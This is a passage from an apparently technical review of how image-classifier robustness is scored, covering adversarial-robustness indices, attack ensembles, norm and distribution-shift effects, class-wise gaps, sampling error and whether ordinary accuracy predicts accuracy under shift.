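C6, which was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, has the highest index on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, at 87.7%. At the usual budget of 8/255, it comes third with a robust accuracy of 66.7%, behind C4 (67.9%) and C19 (67.8%).

The index divides each model's area, which is its mean minimal perturbation, by the same number, so it ranks models exactly as the mean minimal perturbation does. A new model can raise the frontier and lower the index of every model already in the pool, but it can't change their order. Scionis and colleagues list the index's dependence on the pool as a limitation and have published their reference pool so that others can use the same frontier.

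The index also gives a lot of weight to images that are very hard to attack, as any mean distance does. C8, a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ1 attacks, classifies 62.2% of images correctly at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which ranks it 14th of 20. It ranks third by the index, so it must do comparatively well at much larger budgets, which doesn't help an owner who expects only small perturbations.

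The published tables contain both the index and the robust accuracy at the usual budget for every model, which is enough to calculate how well the two rankings agree:

| Models | Norm | Pairs in the same order | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 183 of 187 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 162 of 190 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 41 of 45 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 43 of 45 | 0.91 |

The single-budget ranking mostly agrees with the ranking from the whole curve. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the most heavily used setting, the two rankings put 98% of model pairs in the same order, excluding three pairs formed by three models that tie at 0%. Under ℓ2 on the same dataset, they order about one pair in seven differently.

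Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models, I1 and I3, whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the usual budget. Their tables imply other crossings, because a model that trails at the usual budget but has the larger area under its curve must lead at some other budget. This is true of eight ℓ∞ pairs. For example, I2 is slightly ahead of I1 at 4/255, with 46.1% against 45.3%, but I1 has an index of 74.1 and I2 has 65.9.

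An average over the whole curve still depends on where the curve ends, and no classifier could be expected to withstand a large enough perturbation. Risse and colleagues looked for this limit by measuring the distance between images of different classes. The closest pair was 0.27 apart in ℓ∞ in CIFAR-10 and 0.07 apart in a set of German traffic signs. They treat the full distance as the limit, but half of it is enough, because an attacker can move either image to the midpoint, where the classifier can give only one answer. The limit is therefore about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and 9/255 for the traffic signs, so a budget of 8/255 is modest for the first dataset and close to the limit for the second.

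### A better search

An attack can miss the smallest perturbation that works, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. A ranking goes wrong when this gap is much wider for some models than for others.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) showed that attacks differ greatly in how small a perturbation they find. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, in more than 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Every attack had the same maximum number of queries (forward or backward passes through the network). A limit on steps would have favoured attacks that do more work per step. The benchmark also kept the best perturbation from each run, whereas many implementations return the last one, which may be worse.

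Cinà and colleagues score an attack by comparing it with the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each image. If ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attacks bring robust accuracy to zero, the optimality of attack a is

ξ(a) = (ρε₀ − area under the curve from a) / (ρε₀ − area under the best curve).

Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest perturbations found by any attack have sizes 1 and 3. Then ε₀ is 3, and the best curve has an area of 2. An attack that needs perturbations of sizes 1.5 and 3 gives an area of 2.25, so its optimality is (3 − 2.25)/(3 − 2) = 0.75. An optimality of 1 means only that no other attack in the collection did better.

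Very few attacks outperform all others. Different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results, and five programming errors were found in published attack code. A model's measured robust accuracy can therefore depend on which software library the tester uses.

Scionis and colleagues use the same measure of optimality to choose combinations of attacks. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including their own adaptation of the projected gradient descent used in AutoAttack. Most of the attacks can restart from five random points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Starting with no attacks, the selection procedure repeatedly adds the queries that bring the largest gain in average optimality per query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Each larger combination extends the smaller one, so a tester can start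 with a smaller one and continue the same run later.

They chose the combinations on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the choice didn't depend much on the particular models. With 12,000 queries, the combination came at least as close to the best known curve as AutoAttack did on all 13 test models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞.

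At the usual budgets, the gain was smaller and depended on the norm. Under ℓ2, the 13 test models' robust accuracy was on average 1.5 points lower against the combination than against AutoAttack. The largest difference was for I3, which had a robust accuracy of 20.3% against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the combination. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was still stronger, by 0.2 points on average.

These corrections barely affect the ranking. On ImageNet under ℓ2, where the corrections were largest, only I9 and I10 change places, and those two models were 0.2 points apart before and 0.1 afterwards. This supports using a standard attack to rank models like those in the pool.

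A weak search can be enough to reject a model. More queries can only lower a curve, so if a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, further attacks on the candidate can't change the result. For example, Scionis and colleagues could reject C9 in favour of C6 under ℓ∞ after a third of the full number of queries. Accepting a model after a weak search is riskier, because its curve may still fall.

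Defences that interfere with the search itself have caused much larger errors. Since about 2017, researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstand the standard attacks. Others have then designed an attack for each particular defence, called an adaptive attack, and reduced its robust accuracy to a small fraction of the published figure, sometimes to zero.

The rounding defence described earlier leaves gradient-based attacks with no direction to follow. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the rounding, can apply it when calculating the output but leave it out when calculating the slope, which gives a usable direction again. If a defence adds random noise instead, the attacker can average the slope over many random draws. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2018), discusses defences of this sort.

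An adaptive attack can move a model from the top of a ranking to the bottom, which a moderate improvement in a standard attack rarely does. A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a defence that its designers never saw. One of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients, so it can catch some cases of gradient masking. Leaderboards also restrict which models they accept. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) follows RobustBench in considering only models that always give the same output for the same input, have non-zero gradients and don't run an optimisation procedure while making a prediction. A standard attack is much more likely to rank these models fairly.

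The index from *Adversarial Frontiers* needs the same restriction. All the attacks in its pool are white-box and gradient-based, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks don't faithfully test defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable components. *RoBIC* (2021), another benchmark, reports white-box and black-box robustness separately, which can help expose masking. If an attack without access to the gradients finds smaller perturbations than one with access, the gradients are probably misleading, and a combined score would hide the discrepancy.

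### Another kind of perturbation

Changing the norm can reverse a ranking even with one input and two simple classifiers. Suppose the input has two features, with values 1 and 0.6. Classifier A uses the sign of the first feature, and classifier B uses the sign of the sum. To make A err, an attacker has to lower the first feature by 1, so Δ is 1 in every norm. To make B err, the attacker has to lower the sum by 1.6, and can do so by lowering each feature by 0.8. That perturbation has size 0.8 in ℓ∞ and 1.13 in ℓ2, and no smaller one works in either norm. A is therefore more robust under ℓ∞, and B under ℓ2.

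A and B are linear classifiers. Göpfert and colleagues prove that changing the norm only stretches or compresses a linear classifier's robustness curve. The amount differs between classifiers, so two curves can cross in one norm and not in another. For classifiers with curved decision boundaries, such as neural networks, changing the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve.

When the budgets are equal, robustness under ℓ∞ carries over to other norms. For example, any perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of ε is also within an ℓ∞ budget of ε. But the usual ImageNet budgets are 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 3.0 for ℓ2, which is about 190 times larger, and at these sizes each budget allows perturbations that the other does not. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can switch nine colour values from one extreme to the other, which far exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Small changes to all of the roughly 150,000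 colour values in a standard input image can stay within the ℓ∞ budget but have an ℓ2 size of about 6, twice the ℓ2 budget.

Models I1 and I2 show how much this can matter. Both were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and at the usual ℓ∞ budget they are almost equal:

| Norm | Usual budget | Robust accuracy of I1 (%) | Robust accuracy of I2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 45.3 | 46.1 |
| ℓ2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 25.6 |
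| ℓ1 | 40 | 8.1 | 36.1 |

Someone choosing between them by ℓ∞ score would have no reason to prefer I2, although I2 is more than four times as likely to withstand an attack in either of the other norms.

For CIFAR-10, the ranking barely holds when the norm changes from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. Only 102 of the 190 pairs of models have the same order under both indices, which gives a τ of 0.07. Even that small agreement is due to three weak models that come last in both norms. Among the other 17, more pairs reverse their order than keep it (τ = −0.29). C6 ranks first under ℓ∞ but 16th under ℓ2.

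The norm used in training explains much of the change in ranking. C10 and C11 share a network design and come from the same research group. C11 was trained against ℓ2 attacks and ranks first under ℓ2 but 12th under ℓ∞. C10 was trained against ℓ∞ attacks and ranks 13th under ℓ2 and ninth under ℓ∞. C16, trained against ℓ0 attacks, has the highest ℓ0 index but a robust accuracy of 0.0% at the usual ℓ∞ budget. Training against several norms doesn't fully solve the problem. C9 was trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and ranks second under ℓ0 and third under ℓ1 but 15th under ℓ∞.

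Rankings agree more closely when the models share a training norm, but the agreement can still be weak. Among the 12 CIFAR-10 models trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, τ between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 indices is 0.39. Among the 10 ImageNet models, all of which had ℓ∞ training, it is 0.73. Scionis and colleagues calculate a separate index for each norm and don't combine them, so each model gets four numbers.

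Attackers can also make changes that are large in every ℓp norm but leave the content of an image easy to recognise. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks that defenders were unlikely to have trained against. One uses the ℓ1 norm. Elastic warps the image, JPEG alters its JPEG-compressed form, and Gabor covers it with patterned noise. Fog and Snow add artificial weather and adjust its details to cause an error. Light snowfall placed by the Snow attack revealed more weaknesses than heavy snowfall placed at random.

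Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so Kang and colleagues compare each model with a specialist, a standard network trained against the attack in question. They run every attack A at six sizes and calculate

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the specialist's accuracies).

The overall score, mUAR, is the average of UAR over the six attacks.

The main experiment used 48 adversarially trained networks and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The results for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks show what happens as the training budget grows:

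| Training budget | Ordinary accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ score | Average over unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The ℓ∞ robustness score and the average score over the other attacks both rise as the training budget increases to 4/255. Beyond that, the ℓ∞ score keeps improving for a while, but the average gets worse. A developer who chose the budget by the ℓ∞ score would pick 16/255 and get a model that is worse than the 4/255 one against most other attacks and less accurate on ordinary images.

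Training against ℓ2 attacks worked better, reaching an average of 50.7. Combining ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training took twice the computation and raised the average only to 50.9. Across the undefended network and the 12 networks trained against only ℓ∞ or only ℓ2 attacks, τ between the ℓ∞ score and the average over unforeseen attacks is 0.51. The ℓ∞ score separates defended from undefended networks well, but the three networks with the highest ℓ∞ scores rank fifth, seventh and tenth on the average. The results are from 2019, and the attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes them easier to withstand than attacks that succeed with any error.

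MultiRobustBench, published four years later, covers more attacks but only CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types include three ℓp norms, colour shifts, two kinds of spatial distortion, two JPEG attacks and an attack limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. Their competitiveness ratio for a model under one attack at one strength is

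CR = 100 × (the model's accuracy) / (the specialist's accuracy),

where the specialist is a small network trained against exactly that attack. The benchmark has one leaderboard for the average of this ratio over all 180 attacks and another for its lowest value.

The ratio is similar to UAR, but the order of averaging changes the score. Suppose a model is 80% accurate under a weak version of an attack and 5% accurate under a strong one, while the specialists reach 85% and 25%. Kang and colleagues add up the accuracies before dividing, which gives 85/110, or 77%. Dai and colleagues average the two ratios, which gives 57%, because their method counts failure under a strong attack more heavily.

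The two leaderboards have very different scores and different winners. The best average ratio was 67.76, from a model trained against three norms with extra data, with an ordinary accuracy of 88.87%. The best worst-case ratio was 3.30, from a model with an ordinary accuracy of 72.47%. This means that under some attack the model is right on at most 3.3% of images, when random guessing would be right on 10%. The top three models by worst-case ratio rank fourth to sixth by average ratio.

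The right choice between average and worst case depends on the attackers. If many attackers each use whatever tool they have, an average is reasonable, preferably weighted by how common each attack is, which the ratio's definition allows. An attacker who can study the model first will pick the most harmful attack, so the average is far too optimistic. The worst-case ratio can also be too optimistic, because it selects one attack for the whole test set. If a model classifies half of the images correctly only under fog and the other half only under snow, its accuracy is 50% under each attack, but 0% against an attacker who can choose for each image. AutoAttack avoids this overestimate by combining its four attacks image by image.

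The worst case is a poor basis for ranking when every model fails badly under at least one attack. Kang and colleagues also tested eight networks without adversarial training, whose average scores over the six unforeseen attacks ranged from 12.0 to 23.2. The best network used AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits. All eight scored lowest on the JPEG attack, at 1.8 or 1.9. A worst-case ranking would barely separate the AugMix network from the weakest one, although AugMix roughly doubled robustness to several of the other attacks.

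A single type of attack can also determine whether a change in training raises or lowers the worst-case score. When Dai and colleagues trained networks for longer against the visual-similarity attack, the average ratio generally rose but the worst-case ratio fell. They traced the fall to the elastic attacks, which warp the image. For every other type of attack, the lowest ratio improved with more training.

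## How much does the score depend on the data it is measured on?

Robust accuracy can differ by tens of points between two sets of images, even when the attack and type of network are the same and neither set is harder to recognise. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) began *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* by comparing MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best ordinary accuracies on the two sets differ by less than three points, but adversarially trained networks had a robust accuracy of 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack could change each MNIST pixel by about ten times as much (ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 and 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1).

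### Same pictures, different pixel values

MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, while CIFAR-10 photographs are full of intermediate values. To see whether this matters, Ding and colleagues made CIFAR-10 more like MNIST by replacing each pixel value x with

½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p),

where p is the saturation level. At p = 2 nothing changes. Higher levels push values towards 0 or 1, so that 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16, and at p = ∞ every value is 0 or 1. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on the same version. The results therefore show how robust a network the same training method produces from different data, and not how a finished network copes with a change.

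| Saturation level | Accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Accuracy, adversarial training (%) | Robust accuracy, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| 2 (original) | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| ∞ | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

Between levels 2 and 16, accuracy under ordinary training falls by about two points, while robust accuracy nearly doubles. In the reverse experiment on MNIST, blurring the edges of the digits lowered robust accuracy from 95.1% to 83.1%, but ordinary accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.0%. Ding and colleagues also brightened and darkened CIFAR-10 images, as a different camera setting might, and robust accuracy again varied far more than ordinary accuracy.

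The data can change which of two networks looks more robust. Ding and colleagues trained a narrow network and one four times as wide. On the original CIFAR-10 images, the narrow network had higher robust accuracy, at 45.5% compared with 43.2%. At saturation level 4, the wide network led by 64.0% to 60.4%. They trained only one network of each width per level, so random variation in training could explain part of the difference, but the wide network stayed ahead at every higher level.

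Part of the explanation is mathematical. A reversible change to the images can't lower the accuracy of the best possible classifier, because the classifier can undo the change before it decides. But the change can move images closer to the boundary between classes. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that a perfect classifier can solve, using images whose pixel values are all random between 0 and 1. In the first, the label depends on whether one particular pixel is above 0.5. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can change the answer only when that pixel is within 0.031 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of images. In the second, the label depends on whether the average of all 3,072 values is above 0.5. The attacker can shift the average by 0.031, and the average is almost always within 0.031 of 0.5, so nearly every image is open to attack.

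Ding and colleagues tested two explanations for the higher robust accuracy on saturated photographs, and neither fully accounted for it. The first was that the attacker has less room because a pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. They rejected this because letting the attack leave the valid range hardly changed robust accuracy (from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original images, and from 79.7% to 79.4% at full saturation). The second was that saturation moves the classes further apart. Robust accuracy did rise with the distance between classes, but that distance didn't explain all of the differences. When they reduced the contrast of a purely black-and-white MNIST until its classes were as close together as those of a blurred version, robust accuracy was still 98.5% on the low-contrast version and 89.6% on the blurred one.

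They left the question open, but a simpler mechanism fits at least the extreme cases. If every pixel is 0 or 1, a network can learn to round its input, which removes any change smaller than 0.5. The low-contrast digits had values of 0.105 and 0.895, and a change of 0.3 can't move either past 0.5. This rounding is a real defence, not gradient masking, but it depends on pixel values falling into two well-separated groups, which they don't in most photographs.

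### A finished model on new images

For a buyer, the images usually change after the model has been trained. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *OODRobustBench* with 706 models, most of them adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They tested each model on the type of attack it had trained against, at the usual budget, using images that were already foggy, noisy or from a different collection. These images came from 23 shifted sources. Eight were natural shifts, four for each dataset, such as re-collected test sets and artistic renditions of the same objects. The other 15 were synthetic corruptions at five levels of severity. AutoAttack would have taken too long for so many tests, so they used an attack about 32 times faster, whose results on the original images differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

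Under distribution shift, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. Some shifts caused much larger losses. The CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks lost an average of 30 points under fog and 38 on artistic renditions.

The ranking of the models changed much less. For most of the shifts, a straight line predicting robust accuracy on the shifted images from robust accuracy on the original ones had an R² above 0.9, meaning that it accounted for more than 90% of the variation between models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) had found such a trend in 39 models and three shifts, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) had reported one for ordinary accuracy without an attacker. The larger study is the best evidence that a robustness score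 can rank models on data other than its own test set.

An R² above 0.9 can still flatter the score, because it rises when the pool contains very weak models as well as strong ones. Li, Wang and colleagues trained 519 of the 706 models themselves, and many of those differ only in settings such as batch size. Their tables of leading models allow a stricter check, using the average over natural shifts and corruptions:

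| Models | Pairs in the same order | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ (20 models) | 178 of 190 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 (19 models) | 168 of 171 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ (20 models) | 168 of 190 | 0.77 |

The first row covers the top ten models and ten from further down the list, while the other two rows cover only the top of the list. The ranking holds up well even among the top models, although about one pair in nine changes places on ImageNet. Models with close scores on the original images can still differ more on shifted ones. Two transformer networks, ViT-B and XCiT-L12, had robust accuracies of 48.3% and 47.9% on the original ImageNet images, but 20.4% and 15.8% on the shifted ones.

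The trend is weakest under noise, fog and changes of contrast, on artistic renditions of CIFAR-10 objects, and on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard networks tend to get wrong. For several of these shifts, the trend weakened further when Li, Wang and colleagues removed the poorer CIFAR-10 models. This matters for a buyer, who is choosing among the better models.

Some individual models fall far below the line. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with a method called HAT, had a robust accuracy of 60.9% and lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other HAT networks did not collapse, including one that used the same kind of extra training data. Networks trained with AutoAugment, a popular method of altering training images, collapsed consistently. Knowing the training method is therefore not always enough to predict a collapse, and testing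 the finished network under noise is an easy precaution.

The score is a much worse predictor of the level of robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ table fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, and the worst from 43.3% to 25.3%. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that more robust models lose more, so progress on the original test set brings diminishing returns. This holds in percentage points, but the best model kept a larger share of its robust accuracy (63%) than the worst (58%). Returns are clearly poor under fog on ImageNet, where the fitted line has a slope of about 0.1, so ten more points on the original images would add about one point in fog.

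As with ordinary accuracy, correcting the forecast with a fitted line normally requires labelled images from the new setting. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a possible way to avoid needing those labels on two CIFAR-10 shifts. They measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer on attacked images, since comparing answers requires no labels. Agreement on the original images predicted agreement on the shifted ones with an R² of 0.99 for a re-collected test set and 0.95 for impulse noise. If the line for agreement matches the line for robust accuracy, an owner with several models could use the agreement line to estimate the robust accuracy line.

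### Differences between classes

Robust accuracy on a single test set is an average over classes, which can differ widely. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, cite earlier work that found gaps of more than 30 points between classes in the same model. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 networks and found that the classes fell into a strong group and a weak group, which were far apart under both standard adversarial training and TRADES, a widely used variant. The paper's own training method narrowed the gap, but its average was slightly lower than that of TRADES.

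Shah and colleagues split the GREAT Score by class for 22 models. The score measures how far the correct class's probability exceeds that of any other class, so it shows where a model is uncertain or wrong, even if it is doubtful as a certified distance. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four. The models were trained in different ways, so the low scores are probably due mostly to the images, because cats and dogs look alike, while cars resemble few of the other classes.

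The mix of classes can decide which model comes out ahead:

| Model | Average | Cat | Dog | Automobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.218 | 0.336 | 0.652 |
| Rebuffi_extra | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.368 | 0.616 |

Augustin2020 has a higher average score than Rebuffi_extra when all ten classes are equally common. For a user whose photographs were half cats and half dogs, Rebuffi_extra would score 0.33 and Augustin2020 0.28. Label shift, a change in how common each class is, reverses the ranking here without altering any image.

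Such reversals are uncommon in this set of models. Ranking the 17 models by their score on their weakest class instead of their average score keeps 121 of 136 pairs in the same order (τ = 0.78). The average therefore usually shows which of two models does better on its weakest class, but it doesn't show how low that class's score is.

Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models treat their classes less equally, based on the gap between the highest and the lowest class score. But that gap tends to grow when all scores grow. Their own relative measure, a version of the Gini coefficient of inequality, shows more equal treatment in the models with higher scores. It lies between 0.105 and 0.142 for the five CIFAR-10 models with the highest average scores, and between 0.177 and 0.327 for the other twelve. The absolute gap also depends heavily on confidence. Wu2020 and Augustin2020 have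 almost the same robust accuracy on RobustBench, 73.7% and 72.9%, but gaps of 0.11 and 0.43. This is therefore weak evidence that robustness conflicts with equal treatment.

Two of the five ImageNet models scored 0.000 on at least one class. The formula gives zero to every misclassified image, so even without an attack, these models must classify nearly all images of that class either wrongly or correctly by only a tiny margin. Their overall robust accuracies of 25% and 26% do not show this.

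### Sampling error

Even with the source of the images fixed, a different random sample would give a slightly different score. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 images and a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 3.1 points, so the interval runs from 46.9% to 53.1%. With 10,000 images, the margin shrinks to about one point. A class that makes up a tenth of a 1,000-image test set has only 100 images, so its margin is almost ten points. Comparing classes therefore requires a far larger test set than measuring the average.

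The margin of error is larger for the difference between two models' scores than for a single score, because both scores contain error. If each model is right on about half the images and the two samples are independent, the margin is 4.4 points for 1,000 images and 1.4 for 10,000. Many leaderboard gaps are smaller than these margins. The ten best CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ table of Li, Wang and colleagues range from 70.7% to 64.7%. With independent samples of 1,000 images per model, the gap between first and tenth place would exceed the margin, but the gap between third and tenth would not. With 10,000 images, only one of the nine gaps between neighbours would exceed it, the 1.8 points between second and third place. Scionis and colleagues tested models C4 and C19 on 1,000 images, and their scores differed by one image.

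Li and colleagues, who devised the GREAT Score, ranked ImageNet models by their robustness to AutoAttack on 10,000 randomly chosen images. They repeated this 100 times and compared each ranking with the one from all 50,000 test images. The ranking coefficient averaged 0.907, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

These margins are too pessimistic when both models face the same images, as they do on most leaderboards. If an image is easy for both or hard for both, it says nothing about which is better, and only the images on which exactly one model succeeds count. Let b be the number that only the first model gets right under attack, and c the number that only the second gets right. The difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its 95% margin is approximately

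1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose two models score 52% and 50% on the same 1,000 images. If the first model alone is right on 40 images and the second alone is right on 20, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.5 points, and the first model is very probably better. If those counts are 110 and 90, the margin is 2.8 points, and the order is uncertain. Treating the two scores as if they came from independent samples would give a margin of 4.4 points in both cases.

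The paired calculation requires each model's result on each image, which a table of percentages doesn't contain. It also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and if all 20 were equally robust, testing each pair at the 95% confidence level would still show a significant difference in nine or ten of them on average.

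## Does ordinary accuracy already predict accuracy under shift?

When there is no attacker, testers can measure robustness directly by comparing a model's accuracy on shifted images with its accuracy on ordinary ones. Researchers make this comparison in three main ways, which can rank two models differently. But if ordinary accuracy closely predicts accuracy under shift, the choice of method hardly matters, and ordinary accuracy could itself serve as the single robustness score.

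### Three ways to score a shift

The simplest score is the accuracy ratio, as used by Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*:

R = (accuracy on shifted images) / (accuracy on ordinary images).

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% has a ratio of 0.8. So does one that falls from 50% to 40%, although it makes more than twice as many errors after the shift. A model that guesses at random among ten equally common classes is right on 10% of images before and after the shift, so its ratio is a perfect 1. Laugros and colleagues warn about this and only compare ratios between networks with similar ordinary accuracy. Even a difference of a few points in ordinary accuracy matters. In their tests, a standard network and one trained on attacked images both kept 78% of their accuracy when the images were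 brightened. But their ordinary accuracies were 73.3% and 69.4%, so the first was right on about 57% of the brightened images and the second on about 54%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored their ImageNet-C benchmark by errors instead. For each corruption c, they add up a model's error rates E over five levels of severity s, and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, c, s) / Σ E(AlexNet, c, s).

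The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and a value of 1 means roughly as many errors as AlexNet. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it can also change which model scores better. Suppose AlexNet errs on 90% of noisy images and 50% of brightened ones. Model A errs on 45% and 40%, which gives corruption errors of 0.5 and 0.8 and a mean of 0.65. Model B errs on 63% and 25%, which gives 0.7 and 0.5 and a mean of 0.60. B has the better score, yet A has the lower average error rate (42.5% against 44%). This happens because AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightened images, so each point of error there counts 1.8 times as much as a point under noise.

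Random guessing gets a poor mCE, as it should. But mCE also counts the mistakes a model would have made without any corruption, so it partly measures ordinary accuracy. Relative corruption error removes them by subtracting each network's error on uncorrupted images, E₀, before dividing:

relative CE(f, c) = Σ [E(f, c, s) − E₀(f)] / Σ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E₀(AlexNet)].

This brings back the problem with the ratio, because a random guesser loses nothing and scores a perfect 0.

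*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) reports both mCE and relative error for more than 40 ImageNet classifiers, averaged over 14 shifts of its own. It concludes from the relative error that VMamba, a recent type of network, is more robust than comparable transformers and convolutional networks. VMamba's relative error is 0.574, against 0.686 for the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, but ConvNeXt-B has a slightly lower mCE, at 0.359 against 0.371. A ResNet-50 from CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images from the web, also has a lower relative error than ConvNeXt-B, at 0.587, although its accuracy is 11 or 12 points lower at every severity, including zero.

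Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, compares a model with other models of the same ordinary accuracy. They fit a trend β to the results of standard models and define

effective robustness(f) = accuracy under shift(f) − β(ordinary accuracy(f)).

The two models that Taori and colleagues imagined fall from 80% to 75% and from 90% to 76%. If β is the line for the re-collected ImageNet images (1.11 × ordinary accuracy − 20.2), it predicts 68.6% for the first and 79.7% for the second, so their effective robustness is +6.4 and −3.7 points. The first model's positive score means that it has some robustness that its ordinary accuracy does not account for, which is useful to a researcher testing a new training method.

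Effective robustness is also misleading for random guessing. With 1,000 classes, guessing has an ordinary accuracy of 0.1%, and the line predicts an accuracy of −20.1% under shift. Guessing would therefore have an effective robustness of about 20 points.

### The case for ordinary accuracy

A straight line can't hold over the whole range because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. *Accuracy on the Line*, by John Miller and colleagues, therefore changes the scale before fitting. The probit transform Φ⁻¹, the same inverse normal distribution function that appears in the certified radius, stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The trend becomes

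Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b.

A probit line through the results of just AlexNet and ResNet-152 on the re-collected ImageNet images has a = 0.96 and b = −0.31. It can be compared with the plain line:

| Ordinary accuracy (%) | Plain line predicts (%) | Probit line predicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −20.1 | 0.06 |
| 56.5 (AlexNet) | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| 78.3 (ResNet-152) | 66.7 | 67.0 |
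| 90 | 79.7 | 82.0 |
| 99 | 89.7 | 97.2 |

Under the probit line, a model that guesses at random has no effective robustness. The two lines predict similar accuracy under shift for models of middling accuracy, but they differ more for very accurate ones. For the model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%, switching to the probit line would change effective robustness from −3.7 to −6.0 percentage points.

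Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models. Besides convolutional networks and transformers, they included much older methods such as logistic regression, nearest neighbours and random forests. The fits on the probit scale were remarkably close:

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Re-collected images (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
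| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | Re-collected images (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |

Changes in training kept models on the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift. On CIFAR-10, this was true of networks tested after every pass through the data, of different model sizes and settings, and of models trained on as little as 1% of the images. For these shifts, an owner can therefore rank very different kinds of models by ordinary accuracy, without a separate robustness test. This is the best evidence for using a single score, and developers already report ordinary accuracy.

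Even when ordinary accuracy closely predicts accuracy under shift, the prediction can miss differences between similar models. Suppose accuracy under shift has a standard deviation of 15 points across a pool of models. With an R² of 0.99, the typical distance from the fitted line would be a tenth of that, or 1.5 points. Two models with equal ordinary accuracy would then typically differ by about two points under the shift, which is more than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard.

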